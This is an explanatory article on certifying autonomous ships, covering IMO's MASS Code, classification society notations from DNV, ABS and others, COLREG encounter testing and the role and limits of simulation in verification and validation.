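# Simulation-based certification of autonomous ships and what it teaches AI assurance

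## How ships are certified and what an autonomous ship changes

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can operate, to a varying degree, without human interaction. Some carry a crew that supervises the software as it steers, while others have nobody aboard and are controlled by an operator on land. Like any merchant ship, a MASS needs certificates before it may trade, and to get them its owner must satisfy a government that the ship is safe. For a conventional ship, much of the evidence comes from surveyors who inspect steel, engines and lifeboats, and from examiners who test the officers. Navigation software needs a different kind of evidence because the encounters most likely to expose a fault are too rare in sea trials, so developers and certifiers also test the software against simulated ships.

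### Who approves a ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency with 176 member states, writes the conventions on ship safety. The most important is SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The IMO leaves certification to the flag administration, the authority of the state whose flag the ship flies.

Classification societies, such as DNV in Norway and ClassNK in Japan, do much of the technical work. They publish detailed rules for hulls, machinery and control systems, and their surveyors check ships against these rules at the owner's expense. Many flag administrations also authorise societies, as "recognised organisations", to carry out the surveys that the conventions require and to issue certificates in the government's name. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in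 May 2026 and open to voluntary use since 1 July, the certificate still comes from the flag administration or an organisation it recognises. DNV describes its role in autonomous projects as a third-party verifier supporting both the flag administration and the company seeking approval.

Reach Remote 1 is a 24-metre Norwegian vessel that inspects pipelines with nobody aboard. It began work in April 2025 with a crewed support vessel nearby to watch it, and its owner, Reach Subsea (2025), announced in October that it could now work without one. The Norwegian Maritime Authority still allowed this only under a temporary permission. Full flag-state approval for European waters came in February 2026, according to Reach Subsea's *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026). DNV did the surveys. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables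 vital offshore energy operations* (2026) reports that when the owner then wanted to work in British waters, the British authority accepted the Norwegian certification without repeating the checks. It did so because the certification was based on IMO guidelines for approving novel technology, which closely matched Britain's own guidance. One flag state's judgement can therefore allow a ship to work in another state's waters, which makes it more important that the judgement is right.

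The fleet of autonomous ships is still small in late 2026, and people supervise every ship described here. Japan has the largest fleet. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which finances the programme behind it, lists four ships in commercial service: the ferry Olympia Dream Seto, which carries up to 500 passengers, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and the 174-metre cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2. ClassNK certified each of them before the transport ministry did. The foundation rates them "Level 4", a grade borrowed from cars that means the system navigates a designated area without human intervention. Yet experienced crew stay aboard the ferry and can take over by hand, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that the operator would make full use of the autonomous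 functions once the crew knew the system better. In Norway, the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and two smaller cargo vessels, Marit and Therese, sail with people on the bridge while one chief engineer looks after all three from land. Marit had two people aboard in mid-2026, pending final approval, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. Reach Remote 1 sails with no one aboard but is controlled remotely. Its owner calls it "remotely operated", although the British agency calls it "fully autonomous". Four 120-metre Norwegian ferries, built ready for automatic crossing and docking, were behind schedule at a Turkish shipyard in late August, with delivery due in the autumn, according to Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor without its four new* (2026).

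### What the software has to supply

The IMO wrote its older rules on the assumption that a ship has at least a minimum crew, as it acknowledges in the preamble to the new Code. On a conventional ship, the officers are certified in the skill of avoiding collisions, and the ship's own certificates cover only the equipment they use. Once software chooses the evasive turn, the ship's approval process has to establish part of what an officer's examinations and sea time used to establish.

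An autonomous navigation system is one that can navigate a ship without human intervention under specified conditions. It starts from sensors: typically radar, cameras, satellite positioning and a receiver for AIS, the radio signal in which ships broadcast their identity, position and speed. From these the situational awareness function builds a picture of the surroundings and predicts how it will change. A basic prediction concerns the closest point of approach. Let **p** be the position of another ship relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity. If both ships hold course and speed, they come closest after a time

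t = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them is then |**p** + t**v**|. Two ships six nautical miles apart on exactly opposite courses, each making 12 knots, close at 24 knots and meet in 15 minutes.

The collision avoidance system uses this picture and the chart to decide whether to change course or speed or to carry on. Route execution turns the chosen track into rudder and engine commands and compares the ship's progress with the voyage plan. Software may also draw up that plan, but under the Code the master must approve it before the system can use it. Errors at one stage can affect the later ones. If the sensors miss a wooden fishing boat with no AIS transmitter, the collision avoidance system may choose a manoeuvre that would be correct only if the boat were not there. A good result for collision avoidance alone is therefore weak evidence that the whole ship is safe.

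Any of these functions may be performed by software, by someone on board, or by someone in a remote operations centre, from which operators can run some or all of the ship's functions. The centre needs a reliable link to the ship, screens that give the operator enough information to act on, secure records, and an orderly way to pass control back and forth. Only one location may have control at a time, and both must show which one has it. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a Norwegian centre that reproduces the ship's alarms, camera feeds and layout drawings for a technician who follows three ships at once. The economic case depends on one technician following several ships, but two of them may get into trouble at the same time. In SINTEF's account, responsibility for a ship then passes to another shore crew.

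The Code requires one human master to be responsible for the ship at all times. The master may be ashore only when no one is aboard. The override for the navigation system must be simple, take effect immediately and not depend on that system.

Crews also did many jobs that nobody thought of as navigation. They heard fog signals and answered radio calls from other ships, and most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret either, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). They released the anchor, handled tow lines in rolling seas and noticed the smell of smoke. A chief engineer looked after the power supply, ballast water and deck machinery, the tasks listed for the Norwegian shore post in MarineLink's *Kongsberg Maritime Gains Approval to Move Chief Engineer Role to Shore*. Each of these duties must pass to a machine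 or a person on land, and a test of collision avoidance covers few of them.

### The rules for meeting another ship

COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, applies to autonomous ships as it does to all others. Here, an encounter is a meeting between the ship under test (the "own ship") and one other ship (the "target ship") that requires a decision under these rules. Seven of the rules matter most for testing. Rules 13 to 17 apply when ships are in sight of one another, and the summary below covers power-driven ships.

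| Rule | Subject | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Responsibility | Good seamanship always; a ship may depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger |
| 8 | Manner of manoeuvre | Act early, turn or slow down enough for the other ship to notice, and pass at a safe distance |
| 13 | Overtaking | The overtaking ship, which comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (its sideways direction), keeps clear |
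| 14 | Head-on | Both ships turn to starboard (right) |
| 15 | Crossing | The ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps clear |
| 16 | Give-way ship | The ship that must keep clear does so early and by a wide margin |
| 17 | Stand-on ship | The other ship holds course and speed; it may act once the give-way ship is plainly failing to, and must act once the give-way ship alone can no longer prevent a collision |

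Rule 17 is awkward to program because the correct action for most of the encounter is to do nothing, and the system has to recognise when another vessel's failure to act means that doing nothing is no longer correct. Autonomous ships will face this situation because many navigators in some waters follow informal customs instead of COLREG. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, by DNV researchers Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, cites earlier work on these customs.

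The rules also describe encounters between only two ships at a time. With a third ship present, the own ship may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn away from the other. Pedersen and colleagues tabulate fifteen combinations of two simultaneous encounters and list rule 2 for only the six that combine a duty to stand on with a duty to give way. In those six, the specific rules don't settle what to do, and the decision depends on seamanship. Even for two ships, the rules use phrases such as "ample time" without giving a number that a programmer could use.

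### Why trials at sea are not enough

Certifiers distinguish between verifying and validating a system like this. Verification checks that it meets its technical requirements at a given stage of development. Validation checks that it is effective, dependable and safe in real operation, in abnormal and adverse conditions as well as normal ones. Suppose a specification requires the software to pass every ship at half a nautical mile or more. A thousand simulated passes at that distance would verify the requirement, but validation would still have to check whether that distance is enough when a large ship turns late in a strong current.

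In 2023, Pedersen and colleagues explained why trials with the real ship are not enough to answer the second question. A new ship undergoes sea trials, and an autonomous one also needs a period of pilot operation with extra people aboard. Both expose failures that common situations trigger. But Pedersen and colleagues argue that traffic situations follow a long-tailed distribution. The frequent ones occur within the first months or years of service, while others may occur only after 10, 100 or even 1,000 years. Trials cover a fraction of these situations, so the failures triggered by the rest remain in the software when the ship enters service.

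Rare situations can matter a great deal together, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of difficult encounter, and a ship meets each kind once a century on average. A six-month trial would include about five such encounters and leave about 995 kinds unseen. In regular service the ship would meet about ten a year, nearly all of kinds the trial had missed.

Pedersen and colleagues assume the long tail and did not count encounters in real traffic to establish it. Their conclusion only requires that dangerous encounters come in many kinds and that most are rare compared with the length of a trial, which is hard to dispute. Their other premise, that nobody can foresee how a collision avoidance system will fail, matters more in practice. The cause may be a missing requirement, a programming error or poor training data, and software may easily handle situations that trouble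 a human navigator but fail where a human would not hesitate. A list of hard cases from experienced captains is therefore useful but cannot be the whole test.

Simulation allows a much wider search, including situations too dangerous to stage with real ships. Developers can also repeat the same tests after every software update, which is hardly possible with sea trials. Pedersen and colleagues propose a setup in which the system under test steers a simulated own ship among target ships that obey COLREG, obey it in part or ignore it. One program launches the encounters, another evaluates the manoeuvres, and a log records each test so that it can be repeated. Sea trials remain necessary to confirm that the simulated results hold on the water, and simulation can only cover situations that the simulator was built to produce.

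These simulations run in a closed loop, in which the system's commands move a simulated ship and simulated sensors report the new situation back to the system. Engineers classify them by how much of the real product is in the loop. Model-in-the-loop simulation includes only a model of the control algorithm, which suits early design work. Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the actual program on ordinary computers, often faster than real time and in many copies at once, so it is the obvious choice for searching through thousands of encounters. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects the physical controller, with its final software, to a simulator through the same interfaces it will use on board. It generally has to run in real time, so it covers far fewer cases, but it can reveal a delayed message or a mismatched connection that the other two would miss.

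Since the 2000s, engineers in the offshore industry have used hardware-in-the-loop testing on dynamic positioning systems, the computers that hold a drilling or supply vessel in place with its thrusters. They feed the controller a false position signal, or make a simulated thruster fail, and check whether the vessel holds its position or drifts off, which is fairly easy to judge. Testing collision avoidance is harder because it involves other ships, which may behave well or badly, and someone has to decide which of the countless possible encounters to test and what counts as a good manoeuvre in each.

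## The safety standard and approval steps in the MASS Code

Choosing which encounters to simulate requires knowing how safe the ship has to be. Under the MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), a MASS should reach the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The Code gives no numerical value for this standard. It sets out a procedure in which the applicant and the flag administration agree what the standard means for a particular ship, then gather evidence that the ship meets it.

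The MASS Code applies only to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS and their remote operations centres, and only where the flag administration finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover passenger ships, so a ferry such as Olympia Dream Seto still depends on national approval. For cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), IMO invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable. The Code is voluntary even for larger ships, and its provisions use "should" where a binding instrument would use "shall".

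### Which conventional ship?

The comparison with a conventional ship appears in the Code's objectives, approval criteria and risk assessment chapter, but "conventional ship" is not among the 44 terms the Code defines. The baseline could be the average ship of the same type, accidents included, or a well-run ship on the same route.

The safety of an average ship and that of a well-run ship can differ widely. Suppose, to invent an example, that coasters in some strait collide once in 200 ship-years on average, but those with rested officers and working radar collide once in 1,000. A MASS that collided once in 500 ship-years would be safer than the average coaster but twice as likely to collide as a well-run one. The word "expected" suggests the well-run ship, since officers are expected to stay awake on watch, but the wording allows either reading.

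The Code refers applicants to IMO's *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (MSC.1/Circ.1455, 2013) for how to measure the baseline. Governments use these guidelines for designs that the existing rules did not foresee. The Danish Maritime Authority's *DMA RO Circular No 30*, for instance, makes them compulsory for approving alternative energy sources on Danish ships. Their basic criterion is "safety equivalence", meaning that the new design must perform its safety function at least as well as the requirement it departs from. Before the two can be compared, someone must make the safety level of that requirement explicit.

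Showing that a substitute is as safe as what it replaces is fairly easy for a fire-resistant wall. If the rules require a steel division that withstands a standard fire for 60 minutes, a manufacturer can put a composite panel through the same furnace test and time it. Collision avoidance software replaces a qualified officer on the bridge, and the rules do not state how often such an officer may misjudge a crossing ship. The applicant therefore has to estimate how safely officers perform before claiming that the software matches them, and their performance is much harder to measure than a panel's fire resistance.

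If no suitable rule exists for comparison, IMO's guidelines allow assessors to use risk acceptance criteria instead. IMO should preferably set these criteria, but otherwise the flag administration should. Assessors classify each risk as intolerable, negligible or in between, and they must reduce those in between until further spending on safety is no longer justified. The MASS Code adopts these terms but sets no thresholds, and it defines an intolerable risk circularly, as one that is "neither negligible nor tolerable".

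In practice, the standard is whatever evaluation criteria the applicant and the flag administration agree on for the ship. A classification society may do much of the work, but the guidelines list agreement on the criteria and final approval among the decisions a government should keep for itself.

### The missing number

The Code sets no numerical target, but under IMO's guidelines for the procedure it builds on, applicants should specify the expected safety performance quantitatively. A new application of unproven technology also calls for a quantified assessment of every contribution to risk. If administrations follow this advice, each MASS project will have its own numbers, and two flag states may accept different numbers for identical ships.

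The main argument for a common safety target is that the crew of a fishing boat cannot choose which flag an approaching ship flies, so they have an interest in every flag state applying the same minimum. A target would also help to decide how much testing is enough. If the evidence is failure-free operation, showing that collisions are ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as much operation, so an applicant who doesn't know the target cannot plan the tests.

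Still, there are good reasons for IMO not to have set a numerical safety standard. Accident records count collisions but not the many encounters that officers resolved without trouble, so they do not by themselves give a failure rate per encounter. A single figure for all collisions could also hide a serious defect. Software that prevented most of the accidents tired officers cause could have an excellent overall figure and still fail in an encounter that no officer finds difficult. Finally, nobody can observe a very low collision rate before the ship enters service, so the figure in an application would come from a risk model, and reviewers would end up arguing about the model's assumptions.

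The discussion at IMO also raised concerns on both sides. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records warnings against creating regulatory barriers while the technology is still changing, and concern that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee these ships. An administration with few specialists would struggle to check a calculated collision rate, but it would struggle at least as much to judge a qualitative argument that a ship is equivalent. With a calculated rate, it could at least compare the number with the one that a better-staffed administration had accepted.

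Leaving the number to each project is defensible while the Code is voluntary and few ships are under it. That becomes much harder to defend once the Code is mandatory and ports around the world have to rely on the certificates. By then IMO would need to know which criteria administrations had agreed for each type of ship, and whether the ships had met them in service.

### Five steps to approval

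The Code divides approval into five steps. The starting document is the concept of operations, which describes the ship, its tasks and its limits. These limits include the operational envelope within which the whole ship is approved to operate. The "approval basis" in the table is the agreed requirements against which the administration will judge the ship.

| Step | What the applicant supplies | What follows |
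|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, outline design, high-level risk assessment | A first approval basis |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and machines, list of departures from existing rules, verification and validation plan | Agreement on what to test and how |
| 3. Testing, simulation and other methods | Procedures before each test, reports afterwards | Revised design documents and, possibly, a provisional certificate |
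| 4. Final approval | Final design, test evidence, summary of the case for equivalence | Initial survey and full certificate |
| 5. Operation | Revised documents when the ship or its use changes | Regular surveys and, where needed, a new risk assessment |

The steps may overlap, and the administration can accept a different process. The most important requirement for simulation is that the applicant must submit the verification and validation plan for approval in step 2, before the main tests begin. Otherwise, an applicant could choose the tests after seeing the results and leave out the unfavourable ones. The plan can change if results show that it needs to, but each test report must link its results to the plan and the design documents so that a reviewer can see what has changed.

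The plan should cover the high-risk functions identified in the risk assessment, along with the system's safety requirements and boundary conditions. It should describe tests with incorrect or unexpected inputs, including those that arrive out of order or at the wrong time. Testers should also check how systems react to faults, and whether their fail-safe modes, the ship's fallback states, and the cybersecurity features that protect critical components work. The testing must not create new hazards. The plan should include a timetable with intermediate reports so that the administration and any third-party verifier can review progress.

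Most of this list would suit any safety-critical control system, such as dynamic positioning. It has no item for encounters with other ships, the share of possible encounters that the tests should cover, or evidence that a simulator is accurate. An administration that knows to ask for all three can insist on them, because it approves the plan and may request further information.

### Operating before the ship has passed

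A developer must take the ship to sea to complete full-scale tests, but a ship normally needs certificates before it sails. The Code therefore allows provisional certificates for the ship and its remote operations centre, so that operations can begin during step 3, before the full-scale test of the ship. The individual systems must first pass their own tests, and the administration must review and accept the results of any simulation in the plan. The applicant must also update the design documents to reflect those results and get them approved again.

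A provisional certificate is valid only for the period and area the administration specifies. The Code also calls for extra layers of protection during the tests, such as a mode of operation different from the final one. For example, a ship that will eventually sail without a crew might carry one that can take over.

Simulation has its most direct legal effect at this step. If a ship's plan includes simulated encounters, the results must be accepted before the ship can sail among other ships with software that nobody has yet tested on the complete vessel. People on those other ships have not agreed to the risk, but they bear part of it during the provisional period if the simulator makes the software look better than it is. The restricted area and additional safeguards then have to make up for the simulator's error.

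IMO's report notes a request to clarify before adoption whether the flag state or the coastal state was responsible for issuing these certificates. The final text assigns the task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state's government. This does not oblige a coastal state to allow the tests. One delegation reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, so a developer who wants to test off a foreign coast may need to satisfy two governments.

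### What simulation can count for

Annex 1 of the Code includes two provisions on simulation. One recommends model tests or simulations to verify the control system before a full-scale test of the ship. The other allows tests of "certain systems or parts of systems" to include an element of simulation, but "such testing should not replace full-scale testing."

The more plausible reading is that every ship must undergo full-scale testing, however good its simulated results are. A stricter reading, on which every simulated result needs a matching test on the water, is unlikely to be intended, because crews would have to stage near-collisions with real ships, which simulation is meant to avoid. The provision on provisional certificates also supports the first reading, since it treats the full-scale test as a stage that comes after the administration has accepted the simulation.

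Even so, the administration has to rely on the simulator for most encounters. Suppose a ship passes 20,000 simulated encounters and 40 staged at sea. The sea trials provide direct evidence about those 40 and others much like them, but the evidence for the rest comes from simulation. The trials can also be used to check the simulator. If engineers simulate the same 40 encounters beforehand and the real ship closely follows the predicted tracks, the administration has some reason to trust the simulator on the other 19,960. That reason is weaker for encounters very different from the 40, which may well include the most dangerous ones.

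Annex 1 does not explicitly call for this comparison. IMO's 2013 guidelines come closer. They list verifying the results of analytical methods as one purpose of testing, and they include assessments of error and uncertainty among the documents an applicant submits. They also include numerical simulations as a way to demonstrate quantitative performance. An administration that applies the two documents together therefore has good grounds to demand evidence about the simulator itself.

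The Code is less clear about whether an applicant must simulate at all. Its chapter on system design lists "detailed simulation" as part of a structured testing procedure, but the annex only recommends it, and the provision on provisional certificates mentions simulation results "if applicable". The administration has to resolve this when it approves the plan. A small amount of simulation may be enough for a remotely controlled ship whose software never chooses a manoeuvre. But if an administration accepted a plan without simulation for an autonomous navigation system in busy waters, it would be approving the ship largely on trust.

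Simulated results can delay a provisional certificate, but they cannot replace the full-scale test required for a full one. Annex 1 sets no minimum content for that test, such as a number of encounters or a range of weather. A sea trial on a calm afternoon with two cooperative target ships might therefore satisfy the wording while adding little to what the administration knows.

### The master as part of the evidence

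The comparison is between whole ships, including the people who operate them, so the software does not have to reach the standard alone. The Code starts from the view that operating a MASS without any human interaction "has limitations". Crew and remote operators must always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions, with ample time and information to do so. Command may pass from one master to another during a voyage, but the new master must first have time to understand the situation.

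The chapter on manning does not limit how many ships one master may look after. The administration is responsible for judging the workload. In the Code's example, a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, and the assumptions behind the approval may need to be reviewed.

An applicant who excuses a simulated failure by saying the operator would have stepped in may be wrong, because a simulation of the software alone cannot show whether the operator would have had time. Suppose the software detects a fishing boat only three minutes before a collision. If the operator needs 30 seconds to notice the alarm and a minute to understand it, and the ship needs two minutes to turn clear, the intervention comes half a minute too late. The Code therefore requires remote operators to take part in validation, in "real-case scenarios", before certification. Under IMO's guidelines, which are stricter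 on this point, an applicant should not normally claim equivalence by substituting an operating procedure for a safety measure in the design.

### When the software changes

A developer may revise a ship's navigation software several times a year, while the hull changes little between surveys. The Code provides for initial, annual, intermediate and renewal surveys, and for additional surveys after major repairs or modifications. Its examples include software updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of any software system, and changes to the ship's list of remote operations centres.

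An update that makes the ship turn 30 seconds later in a crossing encounter might affect none of those three properties and still greatly affect safety. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so an administration can treat the update as a major modification. Any software change should also prompt a review of the concept of operations, and if that changes, the applicant must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. But these provisions do not expressly require the developer to rerun the simulated encounters that supported the original approval. Since these encounters are easy to rerun, an administration could reasonably make doing so a condition of the certificate.

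Annual surveys include an inspection of operational records, which might show how the software has behaved in real traffic. However, logged data must be stored for only 30 days unless the administration sets a longer minimum, so the detailed log of a near miss in March may be gone by a survey in October.

### Earlier national practice and the road to binding rules

Flag states were approving such ships before the Code existed, and had already found ways to let them operate while approval was still under way. Norway's staged approval of Reach Remote 1 closely resembles a provisional certificate with safeguards that are removed as evidence accumulates. Britain then accepted the Norwegian certification instead of running an approval of its own.

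Japan organised its approvals around a national programme, MEGURI 2040. IMO's report describes the project's second stage, with trials on four ships and two remote operations centres, as an effort to lay regulatory as well as technical foundations. Norway's approach led to a vessel with nobody aboard, while Japan gave the software more autonomy and kept people close at hand. The two records will therefore provide evidence on different questions, and neither will provide much on how the same software performs with no one ready to intervene.

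IMO intends to collect such experience during an "experience-building phase" before it makes the rules binding. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable: work on a mandatory Code in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, through a new chapter of SOLAS. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested that the Code enter into force in 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the date, with the option of revisiting it.

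The committee's next session, MSC 112, is tentatively scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December it has decided nothing. According to IMO's report, the working group ran out of time in May to design the experience-building phase, and the December session is due to work on it. Its draft tasks include a reporting template for administrations to fill in and the specifications for a shared repository. If the template has fields for the agreed safety criteria, the simulated results and the ship's later behaviour in service, IMO will be able to check how well simulation predicted performance before it writes the mandatory Code. A template limited to accidents and operating hours would not show this, because a small fleet may have few accidents to report by 2030.

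## What classification societies ask for

Classification societies' rules are more detailed than the MASS Code, and a flag administration can draw on them when deciding what to require of an autonomous ship. The societies also assess navigation products before any shipowner installs them. Companies tend to announce every favourable result as an "approval", whether the society has studied drawings or watched the finished system steer a ship.

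### What each approval certifies

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in principle | The feasibility of a design that may be unfinished | The final design, and whether the built system works |
| Statement of compliance | A concept or system, measured against a named guideline | Anything outside that guideline or the stated use |
| Type approval | A product, apart from any particular ship | How it performs with a given ship's sensors, engines and crew |
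| Product certificate | A system as part of one ship concept | Its use in other concepts |
| Class notation | Functions installed on one ship, while the ship passes its surveys | The flag state's permission to operate |

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) defines approval in principle, in its *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024), as a statement that a novel design complies with the intent of the rules, subject to conditions that the designer must address later. DNV gave this approval in November 2026 to AUTONOMAST, a kit from the Singapore company ST Engineering that converts crewed vessels into uncrewed ones. In *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle*, Ozberk (2026) cautioned against reading it as "blanket operational approval" for every vessel and mission.

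A class notation is a code in the ship's class record that comes with continuing duties. Under the ABS rules, the owner must maintain the systems, pass regular surveys and submit modifications of approved systems, including software changes, for new approval. ABS makes its notations compulsory for any vessel in its class with a permanently installed autonomous or remote control function.

None of the five documents gives permission to sail. When DNV launched its current notations, it acknowledged that flag and coastal states are ultimately responsible for approval.

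### DNV's route

DNV published its guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, DNV-CG-0264, in 2018, eight years before IMO adopted the MASS Code. The second edition, DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), covers four ways of running a ship. In one, software advises the officer on the bridge. In another, a navigator ashore keeps the watch with no crew aboard to help. In the other two, the engineer works ashore, with or without crew aboard to assist. A person keeps the watch in all four, so the 2021 edition had no predefined concept for software that navigates by itself. DNV put a further revision out for consultation in 2024, according to its *SMM 2024* (2024), and now bases its notations on the revised guideline.

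The guideline describes two assessments. One, concept qualification, covers a whole ship whose way of operating challenges existing regulations. DNV reviews the concept of operations, the safety, design and maintenance philosophies, the strategy for verification and validation, and the test reports. The result helps the flag administration decide whether the ship is as safe as a conventional one. For small craft where no flag state is involved, DNV compares the vessel with others of the same size and operation. This baseline is more definite than the MASS Code's "conventional ship", but it still doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average vessel or a well-run one.

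System qualification assesses a single technology, such as a collision avoidance system, for safety, performance, reliability, availability and maintainability. According to DNV, a supplier can get a type approval by qualifying a system without a specific ship in mind, or a product certificate by qualifying it within a concept qualification. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work at DNV, argue that this division lets a project reuse technology that has already qualified. Earlier projects each had their own qualification process, which they say led to inconsistent interpretations of safety requirements and a great deal of engineering work.

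Since 1 January 2025 DNV has also offered the AROS class notations (for "autonomous and remotely operated ships"), which add functional requirements to this process. According to DNV's *AROS Class Notations*, each notation specifies one of four functions (navigation, engineering, safety or operations), the mode of operation, and the location of control, which may be on board, off the ship or a hybrid of the two.

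The four modes differ in who decides. In remote control, a person elsewhere operates the function. In decision support, software analyses the situation and gives advice, which a person may accept or ignore. In supervised autonomy, the system acts without waiting for approval, but it reports its planned actions to an operator in real time, and the operator can stop it. In full autonomy, an operator intervenes only in exceptional circumstances.

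A ship with the notation AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC), for example, has navigation software that gives decision support on parts of a voyage and works under supervised autonomy on others, with hybrid control. There are 48 possible combinations of one function, one mode and one location, and a ship may have several modes for the same function. The notation doesn't show on which parts of the voyage the software may act alone, so a reader needs the concept of operations to find out.

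DNV's functional requirements vary with the notation. In general, DNV expects a vessel to respond to abnormal events, and to monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the ship. These requirements are deliberately broad. DNV engineer Are Jørgensen says in *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* that fixed requirements cannot fully cover so many novel designs, which is why the risk-based process remains a key part of the scheme. DNV can also assess the safety of a pilot phase for developers who need to experiment and fail before settling the design.

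Simulation enters this process mainly through the verification and validation strategy. The applicant proposes how to test the system, and DNV judges both the proposal and the reports that follow. DNV's overview of the process gives no minimum number of simulated encounters and no pass rate. Vogler and colleagues write that the industry still needs detailed quantitative performance metrics and standardised test methods, among other things. Two ships with the same AROS notation could therefore have been tested in very different amounts of simulated traffic.

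### ABS and the other societies

ABS asks the applicant to assign each function a risk category and submit it for review. The category is based on the consequences of failure and the level of supervision. The level of supervision depends on whether the operator is on board or remote and whether that person must watch continuously, at set intervals or only when needed. Medium- and high-risk functions need more demanding software documentation than low-risk ones.

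The ABS notation also includes the supervision level, which is how closely somebody has to watch the function. For example, AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2) describes a navigation function that operators on board and ashore both check periodically. A DNV notation instead shows who makes the decision. Despite its name, the ABS notation can also be given to functions in which a person still takes part in the decision or the action, so the two schemes are hard to compare by label.

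ABS asks the applicant to submit a plan for approval that separates the items for physical testing from those for simulation. The plan can use model-, software- or hardware-in-the-loop tests, and each test case needs a purpose, a set-up with the model's parameters, an expected result and acceptance criteria. When the applicant moves from a model of the control functions to the actual program, it must run the same cases and compare the results, which can expose errors introduced during coding. ABS also wants the results in a format that allows comparison with an independent simulation on different software.

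Under an ABS notation, the developer must rerun the earlier simulation tests after a software upgrade to check that the software still performs as expected. The MASS Code does not expressly require this, so the notation can close one of the Code's gaps.

The ABS provisions on simulation are mostly about controllers and the machinery they drive. They easily cover a simulated loss of power, but they don't specify how many crossing ships a collision avoidance system should meet, or how badly those ships should behave. The closest thing to a coverage requirement is in the final test of the complete function, which must validate every scenario in the concept of operations and look for unintended effects when the systems work together. The applicant writes the concept of operations, so a scenario left out of it could also be left out of the test. ABS can ask for more tests when it thinks they are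 necessary, but whether it does depends largely on the engineer who reviews the plan.

That final test may take place in the intended environment or in a simulation as close to it as possible. Another clause in the same chapter requires a demonstration of the autonomous function in its "proposed operational setting". Together, the two clauses suggest that the applicant must demonstrate the function at sea but can cover many of the scenarios in a simulator, much as under the MASS Code.

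The 2024 rules left fully autonomous, uncrewed vessels to be handled case by case. *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Schuler, 2026) reported that ABS published separate requirements for uncrewed vessels below 500 gross tonnage on 2 December 2026. The requirements set safety objectives for structure, machinery, autonomous functions and fallback arrangements. Owners of vessels under 24 metres can choose between full classification and independent certification.

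ClassNK also separates rules for ships from the assessment of new technology. Its *Guidelines for Automated/Autonomous Operation on ships* (2020) covers the design, installation and operation of automated and autonomous systems. It offers technology qualification for products that existing regulations don't cover. Ship Technology reports that in 2025 ClassNK qualified SAS-IBS, part of a navigation assistance system from Samsung Heavy Industries, after a novelty assessment, a risk analysis and simulation trials. The report doesn't mention a sea trial. ClassNK's *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023) describes the use of other developers' systems at sea in Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme, where ships on commercial routes, with crews supervising, avoided fishing boats at work.

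The Korean Register qualifies new technology in stages, the third of which deals with system integration. Bureau Veritas, the French society, has guidelines for autonomous shipping called NI641 and separate rules for uncrewed surface vessels, *NR681 Unmanned Surface Vessels (USV)* (2022). It used NI641 for an approval in principle of GAMA, a navigation system that can convert crewed vessels. Sea and Job describes this as a design-level assessment within a defined scope, so it comes early in the process. Lloyd's Register has worked on test methods with KRISO, a Korean ship research institute, and thinks verification and validation need to become more systematic, according to Offshore Energy's *LR and KRISO unite to advance validation and verification processes*.

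### Four approvals and their published evidence

HiNAS Control, a collision avoidance product made by HD Hyundai's subsidiary Avikus, shows how long type approval can take. In June 2023 it passed the third stage of the Korean Register's process, as PortNews' *KR grants first new technical qualification statement for HiNAS-Control* reported. That September DNV issued a design verification report, and the Liberian ship registry, a flag administration, added an approval in principle. A test phase with DNV began a year later. In June 2025 the product received a design certificate against the 2021 edition of the guideline, according to Avikus (2025). It had full type approval by April 2026, when *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* (Payne, 2026) reported it.

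Avikus says that DNV evaluated collision avoidance under COLREG by checking the alarms, the display of navigational information and the control of the ship. It also says that shipyards can now install the product without further verification. Avikus had more than 500 orders for the product when it made the announcement. In the announcement, it doesn't give the number of simulated encounters or the passing distances, list any failures found, or name the ships used in the tests. The choice of ships matters because the product is sold across ship types, and a loaded ore carrier turns and stops very differently from a small coaster.

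The 2025 design certificate concerned decision support, in which an officer is still there to catch the software's mistakes, so the approval is narrower than the phrase "autonomous navigation" may suggest. DNV's regional manager described it as a step towards an AROS notation for decision support.

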